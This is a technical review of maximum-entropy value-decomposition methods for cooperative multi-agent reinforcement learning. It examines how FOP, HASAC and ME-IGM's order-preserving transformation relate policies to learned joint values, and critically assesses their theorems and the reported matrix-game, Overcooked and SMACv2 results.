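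Having several equally good joint actions causes a different problem. If a team earns 1 by matching on A or on B, the softmax puts equal weight on both matches, but two agents that each mix A and B evenly fail to match half the time. AIhub's *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL* (2022) explains that separate policies can represent only one of the optimal patterns. In *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) had two agents steer a point towards one of four goals, and the point moved only if both chose the same direction. A central controller learned routes to all four goals, while the agents with independent policies learned nothing meaningful.

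Wang, Ye and Lu prove that when agents see the full state, for any coordinated random policy, some set of independent policies achieves the same return. In the matching game, for instance, both agents can always play A. The harm comes from training independent policies towards a target they cannot reach.

### Why a policy network can reorder actions

Most maximum-entropy methods for teams are actor-critic methods, in which one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, outputs the policy. When the critic is decomposed into utilities, each agent's actor typically learns by minimising

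average over a drawn from π_i of [ α_i log π_i(a) − Q_i(a) ]

where α_i is that agent's temperature. The exact minimum is the softmax of the agent's own utilities, which has the same ranking as the utilities because the exponential function is increasing. But the actor is a separate network, trained for a limited number of steps on utilities that keep changing, and this loss doesn't penalise a wrong ranking as such.

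At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives two actions with utilities of 1 and 0.9 probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. A policy with these probabilities swapped prefers the wrong action, but its KL divergence from the target is only 0.005. A policy of 0.8 and 0.2 ranks the actions correctly but has a divergence of 0.164, more than thirty times as large. Training would penalize the second policy much more than the first.

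In a method such as QPLEX, a utility gap as small as 0.1 can correspond to a large loss for the team.

Policies also respond slowly when the utility of an action they rarely choose changes. The softmax turns each action's logit into a probability, and the training signal for that logit is proportional to the action's current probability. If an agent has learned to play action A once in a thousand steps and A's utility then becomes the highest, the signal to raise A's probability is very weak at first.

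### FOP and the Individual-Global-Optimal assumption

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FOP*, combined value decomposition with maximum-entropy actor-critic learning. Their Individual-Global-Optimal (IGO) assumption is that the optimal joint policy is a product of individual optimal policies:

π*(a) = π*_1(a_1) × … × π*_n(a_n)

They prove that FOP's policies then converge to the global optimum. IGO plays the part for random policies that IGM plays for greedy ones, but it is much stricter. IGM concerns only the best joint action, whereas IGO fixes the probability of every joint action. Wang, Ye and Lu, whose group also developed FOP, spell out what this implies for the joint value:

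Q_tot(a) = Σ_i (α/α_i) [ Q_i(a_i) − V_i ] + V_tot

V_i is the constant that makes agent i's probabilities add up to 1, and V_tot does not depend on the actions. With fixed temperatures this is a sum, so the theorem does not cover the 3×3 game at any positive temperature.

FOP's network can represent more than this formula because its mixer, like QPLEX's, also takes the joint action as input. Neither the convergence proof nor QPLEX's guarantee covers the added cases. QPLEX's guarantee requires the best action's advantage to be zero, but the bracket in the formula above equals α_i log π_i(a_i), which is negative unless the agent plays a_i with certainty. If the weights can vary with the joint action, a small weight can give a joint action the highest joint value even though every agent ranks its own action last.

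Wang, Ye and Lu tested FOP on a game with four actions per agent and two optimal joint actions. FOP found an optimum in two of five runs. In another two, it did worse than QMIX, which always settled on a suboptimal joint action. QPLEX found an optimum in three runs.

Their own method, MACPF, lets each agent's policy depend on the actions of the agents before it during training. Such policies can match the softmax of any joint value. A second set of policies, independent of one another, learns from the same data and is used after training. The independent policies reached an optimum in every run of the game and performed about as well as the dependent ones on four StarCraft maps. However, MACPF trains them with the loss described above, so they aren't forced to keep their utilities' ranking of actions either.

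### HASAC's sequential updates

Liu and colleagues avoid IGO. Their method, HASAC, learns an unrestricted joint value and has no utilities or mixer. In each round, it updates the agents' policies one at a time in a new random order. Each policy moves towards the softmax of that agent's average joint values for its actions, computed with the new policies of the agents already updated and the old policies of the rest.

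If the values and updates are exact, no update lowers the objective, because an agent can always keep its old policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the team's return plus entropy bonus by changing its own policy alone. They do not prove that this equilibrium is the best one. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for fully correlated policies, that every near-equilibrium is also near-optimal.

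A game in the HASAC paper shows the difference. Two agents earn 5, 10 or 20 if they match on A, B or C respectively, and lose 20 if they don't match. Both start with a probability of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on each of the others. Liu and colleagues calculated the probabilities that exact updates lead to, and the average payoffs below are derived from those probabilities.

| Temperature α | Final probabilities of A, B and C | Average payoff when sampling | Payoff of the most probable actions |
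|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 15 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.74 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.25, 0.28, 0.47 | −7.3 | 20 |

Enough randomness lets the agents escape the poor equilibrium, but too much makes them fail to coordinate. The trained network did somewhat better than the calculation predicted, also reaching C at α = 5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise from sampling stored experience.

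The same table contradicts one of the paper's supporting results, that a single round of updates finds the best independent policies for the current joint value. At α = 1, always playing C would score 20, yet the first update raises agent 1's probability of A to 0.999. The proof invalidly replaces earlier agents' new policies with those of an arbitrary alternative. The guarantee that the objective never falls still holds, because it relies only on the argument that each agent can keep its old policy.

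Raising the temperature does not help in the 3×3 game. With exact updates starting from random play, HASAC's agents would play A less than a third of the time at every temperature. Extra randomness moves them away from the best action, unlike in the game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, where the best action also has the highest average payoff against a random partner.

### The measured gap

Chen and colleagues looked for the mismatch in agents trained with FOP on a SMACv2 battle between two teams of five Zerg units. They compared the learned joint value of the actions the policies chose with the highest learned joint value available. Averaged over five runs, the chosen joint actions had clearly lower values.

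The comparison shows that FOP's policies did not maximise its own joint value, but not why. If the chosen joint actions were sampled from the policies, some of the gap would be by design, because a random policy sometimes takes lower-valued actions even when it ranks them all correctly. The gap is also measured in learned value, which may differ from the return the team would earn. FOP won 35.2% of these battles, against 47.8% for QPLEX, which has a similar mixer but acts on its utilities. This difference is consistent with the gap hurting performance, though Chen and colleagues took QPLEX's figure from another paper.

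Their test on the 3×3 game is easier to interpret. After 10,000 training steps, FOP had learned every payoff correctly, including the 8 for (A, A), yet each agent played A with probability 0.21 and B and C with about 0.4 each. Both policies wrongly ranked A last. Taking each agent's most probable action would not have helped, because one agent's was B and the other's was C, a pair with a payoff of 0.

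A probability of 0.21 is well below the threshold of 0.375. With a partner who chooses A that often, the average reward is −7.8 for A and −2.5 for B or C, so neither agent gains by switching to A alone, just as with independent learners. Two agents following these averages would also reach a probability of 0.21 at a temperature of about 8.4. However, FOP's actors follow utilities instead of averages, so the match does not show how FOP reached 0.21.

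Chen and colleagues attribute the result to policies that fail to follow the joint value. They report FOP's policies and joint values for this game but not its utilities, so there are two possible explanations. The utilities may have ranked A first and the actors failed to follow them, or the utilities may also have ranked A last and the mixer's weights compensated in the joint value. With V_tot set to 9 and temperatures to 1, FOP's formula reproduces every payoff from the observed policies if the weights are about 0.3 when both agents play A, 8.4 when one does and 4.8 when neither does. If the utilities did rank A last, they would be inconsistent with the joint value, and an actor that copied them perfectly would still avoid A.

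The result also conflicts with the original FOP paper, where Zhang and colleagues report convergence to the global optimum in a "well-known matrix game", presumably this one. Different temperatures or training schedules could explain the difference.

### When the drift matters

Drift affects a trained team only if its agents choose actions from their policies. Sampling from FOP's policies in the 3×3 game averages about −3.6, little better than the −4.4 from uniformly random play. A method that keeps utilities satisfying IGM can instead discard the policies after training and have each agent take its highest-utility action. The team then maximises the joint value however far the policies have drifted. HASAC can't do this because its agents have no utilities.

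The policies still matter during training because they gather the data. Each agent plays A 21% of the time, so the team tries (A, A), the best joint action, in about 4% of plays, compared with 11% under uniformly random play. Wang, Ye and Lu's experiments suggest that the choice of data-gathering policy affects performance in practice. When they removed the dependent policies that collected MACPF's data and kept everything else the same, results got worse on all four StarCraft maps they tested.

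The policies also affect the training targets. FOP's successor and HASAC both compute the value of the next step from the joint actions that the current policies would take, not from the best joint action available. If an earlier decision could lead to the 3×3 game, agents with FOP's policies would value that route at about −3.6, excluding the entropy bonus. They would choose any alternative with a payoff of 0 instead, even though the game offers a payoff of 8. The learned joint value would then be wrong for the earlier decision as well, even if it were correct for every payoff in the game.

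## The order-preserving transformation

FOP's policies can diverge from its utilities because separate networks produce the two. Chen and colleagues' method, ME-IGM, instead computes each agent's policy from that agent's own utilities. It uses a learned function called an order-preserving transformation (OPT), which can widen or narrow the gaps between actions' utilities but cannot change their order. ME-IGM works with any mixer that satisfies IGM. It is called ME-QMIX with QMIX's mixer and ME-QPLEX with QPLEX's.

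*Soft-QMIX* (Chen, Huang and Schneider, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes the idea in two stages. Value decomposition first ranks each agent's actions. The transformation then assigns each action a value suited to a stochastic policy while preserving the ranking. After training, the agents need only the ranking to choose their actions.

### Why the ranking survives

The transformation is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

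OPT(x, s) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of one agent's utilities, one for each action, and s is the global state. W₁ and W₂ hold one weight each per hidden unit, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is an increasing function such as the ELU in QMIX's mixer. The output is the list of that agent's policy logits. Every action's utility passes through the same function separately, so the logit of action a is

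Σ_j w₂ⱼ σ( w₁ⱼ Q_i(a) + b₁ⱼ ) + b₂

where j runs over the hidden units. This is QMIX's mixing network with a single input. As in QMIX, a hypernetwork generates the weights and biases from the global state and keeps the weights non-negative.

Suppose an agent's utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the network has two hidden units. The first multiplies the utility by 1 and subtracts 1, and the second multiplies it by 0.5. The output layer adds twice the first unit's output to the second's.

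| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 1 before ELU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 1 after ELU | 1 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Unit 2 before and after ELU | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit | 3 | 0.5 | −1.26 |

Every row has the same order because multiplying by a non-negative weight, adding a bias and applying an increasing function cannot put a lower utility above a higher one. The output layer's weighted sum of these rows keeps that order as long as its weights are also non-negative. If the output layer multiplied the first unit by −2 instead of 2, the logits would be −1, 0.5 and 1.26, and the agent would prefer C.

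Zero weights can create ties between actions. A hidden unit distinguishes between actions only if its weights in both layers are positive. A zero weight in one unit creates no ties if another unit's weights are both positive, but if every unit has a zero weight in at least one layer, all the logits are equal and the agent acts uniformly at random. The transformation can therefore give equal logits to actions with different utilities, but it can't reverse their order or separate actions with equal utilities.

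The softmax also preserves the order. As *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to every input leaves its output unchanged, so the final bias b₂ does not affect the policy.

The choice of σ limits how the transformation can reshape the gaps. The ELU is convex, meaning its slope never falls as its input rises. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that a network with non-negative weights and convex activations can represent only convex functions. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the gap between the top two logits must therefore be at least as large as the gap between the bottom two. The transformation cannot produce logits of 2, 1.9 and 0, which would have the agent try both good actions about equally often and mostly avoid the bad one. Sartor and colleagues prove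 that three hidden layers can fit any increasing function at any finite set of points if their activations level off on alternating sides.

### A single layer as a learned temperature

In the StarCraft experiments on SMACv2, Chen and colleagues used an even simpler, single-layer transformation. They write that two layers would have added many parameters and made the comparison with other methods less fair, although the simpler form may have reduced performance somewhat.

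They do not spell out what the single layer computes, but their settings list no hidden width for it. Presumably it is one linear map:

OPT(x, s) = w(s) x + b(s), with w(s) ≥ 0

If so, the bias drops out of the softmax, and agent i's policy is

π_i(a) ∝ exp( w_i(s) Q_i(a) / α )

which is an ordinary softmax of the utilities with temperature α/w_i(s). The transformation then amounts to a learned temperature for each agent in each state. This is an inference from the formula and the settings, not a description that Chen and colleagues give.

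The table shows the effect on utilities of 2, 1 and 0 when α is 1.

| Scale w | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The row for w = 1 is the softmax without any transformation, and it has the same order as the other rows. An agent could therefore preserve the ranking without a learned function, by applying the softmax directly to its utilities. The transformation adds control over how strongly each agent favours its better actions.

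That control is useful because utilities have no fixed scale. Suppose two agents both have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the mixer is

Q_tot = 3Q_1 + 0.5Q_2

A mistake by agent 1 hurts the team six times as much as the same mistake by agent 2, but their utilities look identical. Without a transformation, both would play their best action 67% of the time. With scales of 3 and 0.5, agent 1 plays its best action 95% of the time and agent 2 only 51%, so most of the exploring is done by agent 2, whose mistakes do less harm.

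Q_tot is a sum of one term per agent here, so with these scales the two separate policies together reproduce the softmax over Q_tot, which is the policy a central controller would use. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the same factorisation for weighted sums in general in their paper on *DICE*, a method for coordinating language models. The trained QMIX mixers that Rashid and colleagues examined were close to linear, so a single layer may lose little on tasks like theirs.

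### How ME-IGM trains

ME-IGM has three sets of parameters, and each has its own loss. One set belongs to the agent network, which all agents share, and the mixer. Another belongs to the transformations, and the last is the temperature α. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play, each sampling its actions from the softmax of its transformed utilities, and the algorithm stores what happens.
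2. It adjusts the agent network and the mixer so that the joint value matches its target.
3. It adjusts the transformations so that the sum of the agents' logits matches the joint value.
4. It adjusts the temperature to keep the policies close to a chosen level of randomness.

The joint value learns from a squared error, as in QMIX, but its target is different:

y = r + γ Q_tot(s′, a′; θ⁻)

In QMIX, a′ is the greedy joint action at the next step. Here the agents sampled a′ from their policies, so Q_tot estimates the return of a team that keeps acting partly at random. The paper's main text gives the target without an entropy bonus. The derivation in its appendix adds the bonus by subtracting the policy's log-probability from later values, and also averages targets over different numbers of future steps. Including the bonus matches the maximum-entropy objective but keeps that objective's bias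 towards routes that allow random behaviour, even though the agents act greedily after training.

The loss for the transformations is the average over stored play of

( Σ_i OPT_i(Q_i(a_i), s) − Q_tot(s, a) )²

If this were zero for every joint action, the agents' policies would together form exactly the softmax of Q_tot. The biases don't affect the policies, but they do affect the loss, because it compares the numbers themselves.

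This loss updates only the transformations. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues state that they stop the training signal at the utilities, and in the 2026 version the two losses update separate parameters. Without that separation, step 3 would also pull the utilities towards values whose transformed sum fits Q_tot. That is close to what VDN does, and it could change the ranking the mixer had produced.

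In step 4, the temperature falls when the policies are more random than the target and rises when they are less random. On SMACv2, Chen and colleagues set the target entropy to 0.24 per agent for the Protoss and Zerg battles and 0.32 for the Terran battles. For comparison, probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 have an entropy of about 0.21, and a uniform choice among three actions has an entropy of 1.10, so the agents stay fairly close to greedy on average. The 2024 version kept the temperature fixed, at 0.03 for battles with five units a side and 0.005 for those with ten.

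ME-QMIX and ME-QPLEX follow the same procedure and differ mainly in the mixer. That difference matters for what the preserved ranking is worth.

### Acting without the global state

The transformations take the global state as input, so the agents can't use them after training, when they act on their own histories. Each agent instead takes its highest-utility action, which also has the highest logit in every state.

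Greedy choice also avoids the loss caused by sampling. Xie and colleagues prove that sampling from a softmax over k actions lowers the average score by at most α log k compared with always taking the best action. With three actions and α = 1, the limit is 1.10. But this limit applies to the logits, and the loss in utility depends on the scale. In the example above, sampling lowers the average utility by 0.05 when the scale is 3 and by 0.68 when it is 0.5.

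*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) makes policies greedy after training for a similar reason. A very strong entropy bonus can leave policies so close to uniform that their returns are low, although their most probable actions may still be good.

Using the state during training can improve the data without giving agents a ranking they could not follow after training. In the earlier road example, the agent cannot see whether the road is clear and ranks waiting above driving on. The transformation can use a large scale when the road is blocked, so the agent almost always waits, and a small scale when it is clear, so the agent drives on more often. With only these two actions, the probability of driving on can rise to one half but no further, because the weights are never negative.

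### The improvement theorem

In maximum-entropy learning for a single agent, each update moves the policy to the softmax of its current values, and a standard proof shows that this never lowers the values. Chen and colleagues ask how much of that guarantee still holds when the agents use summed logits instead of the joint value.

Write F(s, a) for the sum of the agents' logits. The ideal update would choose the independent policies closest to the softmax of Q_tot, measured by KL divergence, and would never lower the value of any joint action. ME-IGM instead uses the softmax of F, which splits exactly into one policy per agent and so needs no search. The theorem says that the values before and after this update satisfy

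Q_new(s, a) ≥ Q_old(s, a) − ε

where

ε ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average of C √( 2 KL(π_old ‖ π_new) )

C is the largest difference between Q_old and F over all joint actions, and the average is over the next state.

The proof begins with the fact that the softmax of F has the highest possible sum of average F and entropy bonus. The new policies therefore do at least as well as the old ones by that measure. The next step replaces F with Q_old on both sides, which introduces an error of at most

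Σ ( π_old(a) − π_new(a) ) ( Q_old(a) − F(a) )

summed over joint actions. This is no larger than C times the total change in probability, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that change by the square root in the theorem. Finally, the same error can occur at every later step, discounted by γ each time, and γ + γ² + … equals γ/(1 − γ).

The printed bound needs correcting because it averages the error over only the next state, while errors at later steps depend on the states the team reaches by then. If F matched the joint value perfectly at the next state but badly one step later, the bound would be zero and the values could still fall. Taking the largest error over all states corrects the bound.

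The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99, a worst mismatch of 0.1 and a KL divergence of 0.01, it allows a fall of 1.4. HASAC's guarantee for exact updates has no such error term, but Liu and colleagues do not constrain how the policies rank actions.

Training also reduces the average squared error over the joint actions in the data, whereas C in the theorem is the worst mismatch over all joint actions. If F is off by 10 for a joint action that makes up one in 10,000 samples, and exact elsewhere, the average squared error is only 0.01, while C is 10. An error like this does little harm if the joint action stays rare. It is dangerous when F is too high, because the new policies may then choose that joint action much more often.

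### When order and fit conflict

In the 3×3 game, the logits that fit the joint value best can rank the actions in the wrong order. Suppose ME-QPLEX has learned every payoff correctly, both agents' utilities rank A first, and the data comes from uniformly random play. The sum of logits that comes closest to the joint value is then VDN's fit to this game, which ranks A last.

The transformation cannot rank A last, so the closest it can get is a scale of zero, which gives all three actions the same logit. Both agents then play at random, the next data is uniform again, and the scale stays at zero. The summed logits are about −4.4 for every joint action, so they underestimate the payoff of 8 for both agents playing A by 12.4. But the utilities still rank A first, so agents that act greedily after training both play A and earn 8.

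A slight preference for A is enough to leave this state. The best fit also favours A once each agent plays A more than 37.5% of the time, and at a temperature of 1, A's logit needs a lead of only 0.18 to reach that threshold. The automatic temperature should help, because uniform play is more random than the target. This makes α fall, and dividing by a smaller α magnifies any small positive scale.

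This conflict does not arise with ME-QMIX in a one-step game. If Q_tot never falls when an agent's utility rises, then the average of Q_tot over the partners' independent choices never falls either. The best-fitting logits then have the right order even without the constraint. The scale can still be zero, but only if that average does not change with the agent's utility.

The same example undermines the stronger claim, in the paper's appendix, that ME-IGM converges to the optimal value. Chen and colleagues treat the error ε as a regulariser that changes during training, and apply an existing theorem that policy iteration converges to the optimum if the regulariser vanishes. In support, they report that the squared mismatch fell by three orders of magnitude during training and that the change between successive policies did not grow.

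However, ε also goes to zero whenever the policies stop changing. The two agents stuck at random play have a KL divergence of zero between updates, so their ε is zero even though they average −4.4. The existing theorem requires a bound that holds for every policy, whereas ε covers only the policies before and after an update. The drop in average mismatch is good evidence that the logits came to track the learned joint value on the states and actions the team visited, but not that the joint value was right or that no better policy existed.

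### What the preserved ranking is worth

OPT guarantees only the link from utilities to policies. The other two links depend on the mixer and its training. OPT does not enlarge the set of joint values that the mixer can represent. If QMIX's utilities rank A last in the 3×3 game, ME-QMIX's policies cannot play A more than a third of the time, and the trained agents avoid it altogether.

The policies can still help indirectly, because training fits the joint value to the data they gather. Whether this improves the ranking depends on the task and the starting point, and the theorem does not cover this effect.

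How much of an agent's action ranking the transformation should preserve depends on the mixer. QMIX ties the whole ranking to the joint value, while QPLEX ties only the top action. Suppose agent 2 always plays A, and the joint values for agent 1's actions are 10 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C. QPLEX can reproduce these values exactly with utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, even though these utilities rank B above C. It does so by putting a large weight on B's advantage and a small one on C's.

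| Agent 1's action | Joint value | Utility | Softmax of the joint value | Policy with OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

If the three actions are equally common in the data, the best single-layer fit has a scale of 0.5, which gives the policy in the last column at α = 1. The agent then tries B, worth 1, more often than C, worth 9. A second layer would not help, since no order-preserving function can put C above B. The greedy choice is still A, so the mistake affects only exploration and the values that depend on it.

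As with FOP, those values can distort earlier decisions, and this can happen even if the policies rank every action correctly. Suppose an earlier decision leads either to the 3×3 game or to a certain reward of 7, and each agent's policy plays A with probability 0.95. Ignoring discounting and the entropy bonus, the game is then worth

0.9025 × 8 − 0.095 × 12 = 6.08

The agents would learn to take the 7, even though playing the game greedily would earn them 8. The error shrinks as the policies become less random, but the entropy target keeps them from becoming fully greedy during training.

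ME-IGM also requires a finite set of actions, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agent network outputs one utility per action, the softmax sums over all actions, and greedy execution compares their utilities. For a robot arm that can turn by any angle, the order-preserving function could still transform each angle's utility, but sampling from the resulting policy and finding its best action would both require a further method.

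## Tests of the order-preserving transformation

Unlike ordinary value decomposition, ME-IGM has agents sample their actions from a softmax, training adjusts how random those actions are, and OPT reshapes each agent's utilities before the softmax. Any of these changes could account for a better result. Chen and colleagues tested the whole method on the 3×3 game, two layouts of the cooking game Overcooked and 15 SMACv2 battles. In three of the battles, they also tested versions with OPT removed or replaced.

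### The 3×3 game

After 10,000 training steps, both ME-QMIX agents played A with a probability that rounds to 1, which earns the full payoff of 8. These are the joint values they had learned:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −14 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −8 | −28 | −30 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −10 | −30 | −32 |

The value for (A, A) is exactly right, but the values for the four joint actions without A are wrong by 28 to 32, since the true reward for each is 0. QMIX assigned −8.5 to every joint action involving A and 0.2 to the other four, and its agents chose (B, B).

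OPT cannot have put A first, because it preserves the utilities' ranking. The two methods also use the same mixer. They differ in their training, mainly in the data the agents gather.

ME-QMIX's joint values are an exact sum of one term per agent, so even VDN could represent them. The value is 8 for (A, A) and falls by 16 or 18 if agent 1 switches to B or C, and by 20 or 22 if agent 2 does. If both agents nearly always play A, VDN's least-squares fit approaches 8 for (A, A), −12 when one agent switches, and 8 − 20 − 20 = −32 when both do, which is close to what ME-QMIX learned.

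A monotonic mixer could have fit the last four joint actions better by valuing them at −12, without changing the rest of the fit. But the errors on those actions had almost no effect on the training loss. If each agent plays B 0.5% of the time and C 0.5% of the time, both depart from A in only one play in 10,000, and errors of about 30 there add only 0.09 to the average squared error. If all nine joint actions were equally common, the same table would have a total squared error of 3,632, against 288 for the best monotonic fit that ranks A first. In the 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also say that errors on rarely visited joint actions matter little.

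QMIX's values suggest that it learned from very different data. The −8.5 is a weighted average of 8 and −12 in which joint A makes up 17.5% of the plays involving A. Independent agents produce that share when each plays A about 30% of the time, so if the fit was complete, QMIX was still learning from nearly random play. Its agents probably explored more than ME-QMIX's, and their 30% rate was below the 37.5% at which A starts to look worthwhile.

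This explains why ME-QMIX stays at (A, A), but not how it got there. Near-uniform sampling at the start should push both agents away from A, as it does in VDN. Perhaps the starting weights or a few early joint plays of A pushed the agents past the threshold. Chen and colleagues write in the 2024 version that the method reaches the optimum "consistently", but they print only one table of values and do not say how many runs ended there.

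### Replacing and removing OPT

The most direct evidence on OPT comes from three SMACv2 battles with five units a side, in which Chen and colleagues compared ME-QMIX with two altered versions. One replaces OPT with an ordinary three-layer network whose weights may be negative, so it can change how an agent's actions are ranked. The other removes OPT and applies the softmax directly to the utilities. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the win rate, in percent, over four random seeds.

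| Battle | QMIX | Softmax on utilities | Unconstrained network | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 68 ± 4 | 73 ± 5 | 58 ± 3 | 74 ± 4 |
| Terran | 68 ± 5 | 67 ± 4 | 61 ± 4 | 70 ± 5 |
| Zerg | 41 ± 5 | 40 ± 4 | 41 ± 4 | 48 ± 5 |

OPT beat the unconstrained network by 16, 9 and 7 points. With four runs each, those gaps are about 6.4, 2.8 and 2.2 standard errors, so the pattern as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance.

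However, the networks also differ in depth. OPT had one layer here, presumably just a learned scale, while its replacement had three and was probably harder to train on utilities that keep changing. A closer control would use three layers with non-negative weights, or keep one layer and allow its scale to become negative.

Chen and colleagues also do not say how the agents with the unconstrained network chose actions during evaluation. If they took their highest-utility actions, as ME-QMIX agents do, the network harmed performance through the training data and targets. If they followed the network's output, they may also have chosen worse actions even with equally good utilities.

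Removing OPT tests the effect of calibration, the control over how strongly each agent favours its better actions, rather than order preservation, because a softmax taken directly on the utilities already preserves their order. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the lower win rates without OPT to misalignment between policies and the joint value.

Calibration gained 1 point in the Protoss battle, 3 in the Terran battle and 8 in the Zerg battle. The first two gains are smaller than the standard deviations of 4 to 5 points, and only the Zerg gain, at about 2.5 standard errors, suggests a real effect. Chen and colleagues also point out that they cannot guarantee policy improvement without OPT, and this explanation fits the comparison better. Without OPT, nothing draws the sum of the agents' logits towards the joint value, so the error in their improvement theorem can be large.

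The unconstrained network also did worse than no transformation in two battles, by 15 and 6 points, and about the same in the third. A learned function between utilities and policies can evidently hurt performance, and the order constraint seems to prevent most of this. But a designer can also avoid it by leaving the function out, which did an average of 4 points worse than the constrained function on these three battles.

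The softmax without OPT scored 5 points more than QMIX in the Protoss battle and 1 point less in each of the others. Maximum-entropy learning alone therefore had no consistent benefit here.

The figures for QMIX, the direct softmax and OPT already appeared in the 2024 version, where Chen and colleagues mention three seeds instead of four and keep the temperature fixed. That version also had a second order-preserving transformation between the agents' networks and the mixer, which let the global state rescale the utilities before the mixer combined them. Adding it raised the win rates to 76%, 72% and 51%, again by less than the standard deviations. The 2026 method omits it.

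### Fifteen StarCraft battles

The largest experiment covers five battle sizes for each of StarCraft's three races. Each method trained for ten million steps per battle. Chen and colleagues ran ME-QMIX, ME-QPLEX, FOP and HASAC themselves and report averages over three seeds. They copied the results of six other methods from an earlier paper by another group, which reported averages without a measure of spread. The six are QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO, IPPO (a relative of MAPPO in which each agent learns its own value estimate) and two versions of a method that learns to predict the enemy units' next states.

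The table shows win rates in percent for eight of the 15 battles. The last column gives the higher of the MAPPO and IPPO win rates in each battle, and the bottom row gives averages over all 15.

| Battle | QMIX | ME-QMIX | QPLEX | ME-QPLEX | MAPPO or IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 70.2 | 75.9 | 53.3 | 69.8 | 58.0 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 53.7 | 78.7 | 58.3 |
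| Protoss, 20 against 20 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 27.2 | 38.3 | 44.5 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 58.4 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 56.2 |
| Terran, 20 against 20 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 23.9 | 45.1 | 52.8 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 40.8 | 49.1 | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.4 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 28.0 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 45.3 | 31.2 |
| Zerg, 20 against 23 | 10.1 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Average of all 15 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |

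Excluding the methods that predict the enemy, the better of ME-IGM's two variants, ME-QMIX and ME-QPLEX, leads in 14 of the 15 battles, although Chen and colleagues write that ME-IGM beats the baselines in every battle by a significant margin. The exception is the Zerg battle with ten units a side, where IPPO won 49.4%, against 49.1% for ME-QMIX and 42.9% for ME-QPLEX. In the Terran battle with five a side, ME-QMIX led QPLEX by only 0.2 points. Picking the better variant after seeing the results also makes the method look better. Taken separately, ME-QMIX leads in 13 battles, and ME-QPLEX leads in ten and ties in one.

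The ME-IGM paper also describes its method as matching or outperforming the two methods that predict the enemy. The stronger of the two beat both ME-IGM variants in ten battles, although it had the advantage of extra information.

Comparing each mixer with and without ME-IGM is more informative. ME-QMIX scored higher than QMIX in all 15 battles, by 7.2 points on average. ME-QPLEX scored higher than QPLEX in 14 and tied in one, with an average gain of 12.7 points. Random variation alone is unlikely to produce such consistent gains, even with three seeds per battle.

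However, a difference in code or settings could explain the gains. When Chen and colleagues ran QMIX themselves for the test without OPT, it won 68% of the five-unit Terran battles, compared with the copied figure of 58.4%. ME-QMIX's gain in that battle shrinks from 11.8 points to 2.2 when measured against their own run. The average gain over the three five-unit battles falls from 10.4 points to 6.6. They report no such run of QPLEX on SMACv2, so ME-QPLEX's larger gains can't be checked in this way.

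A more expressive mixer did not make ME-IGM better overall. ME-QPLEX averaged 40.0% on the Zerg battles, against 36.3% for ME-QMIX, but only 50.1% on the Protoss battles, against 60.4%. One possible reason is that QPLEX ties only each agent's best action to the joint value, so the order OPT preserves among the other actions may mean little. But QPLEX also did much worse than QMIX on the Protoss battles without OPT, so the difference may come entirely from how the mixers train.

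The comparisons with policy-based methods are harder to interpret. MAPPO and IPPO learn only from recent play, so they need more training steps. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues note that MAPPO reaches win rates comparable to QMIX's after 60 million steps rather than 10 million. Stopping at 10 million steps therefore measures how fast the methods learn more than how well they eventually play.

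FOP and HASAC, the two earlier maximum-entropy methods, did very badly in large battles. FOP won 57.1% of the Terran battles with five units a side, 15.8% with ten and 0.2% with 20. HASAC has no results for 20 units. Both methods used the settings from their original papers, which Chen and colleagues did not retune for SMACv2. Policies that rank actions wrongly may have contributed to the poor performance, but FOP and HASAC differ from ME-IGM in too many other ways to isolate that cause from these results.

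### Does more exploration explain the gain?

Agents that sample from a softmax explore differently from epsilon-greedy ones, and may also explore more. To test whether the amount of exploration explained ME-QMIX's advantage over QMIX, Chen and colleagues reduced QMIX's ε more slowly in the five-unit Protoss battle. QMIX did no better, and ME-QMIX still outperformed it.

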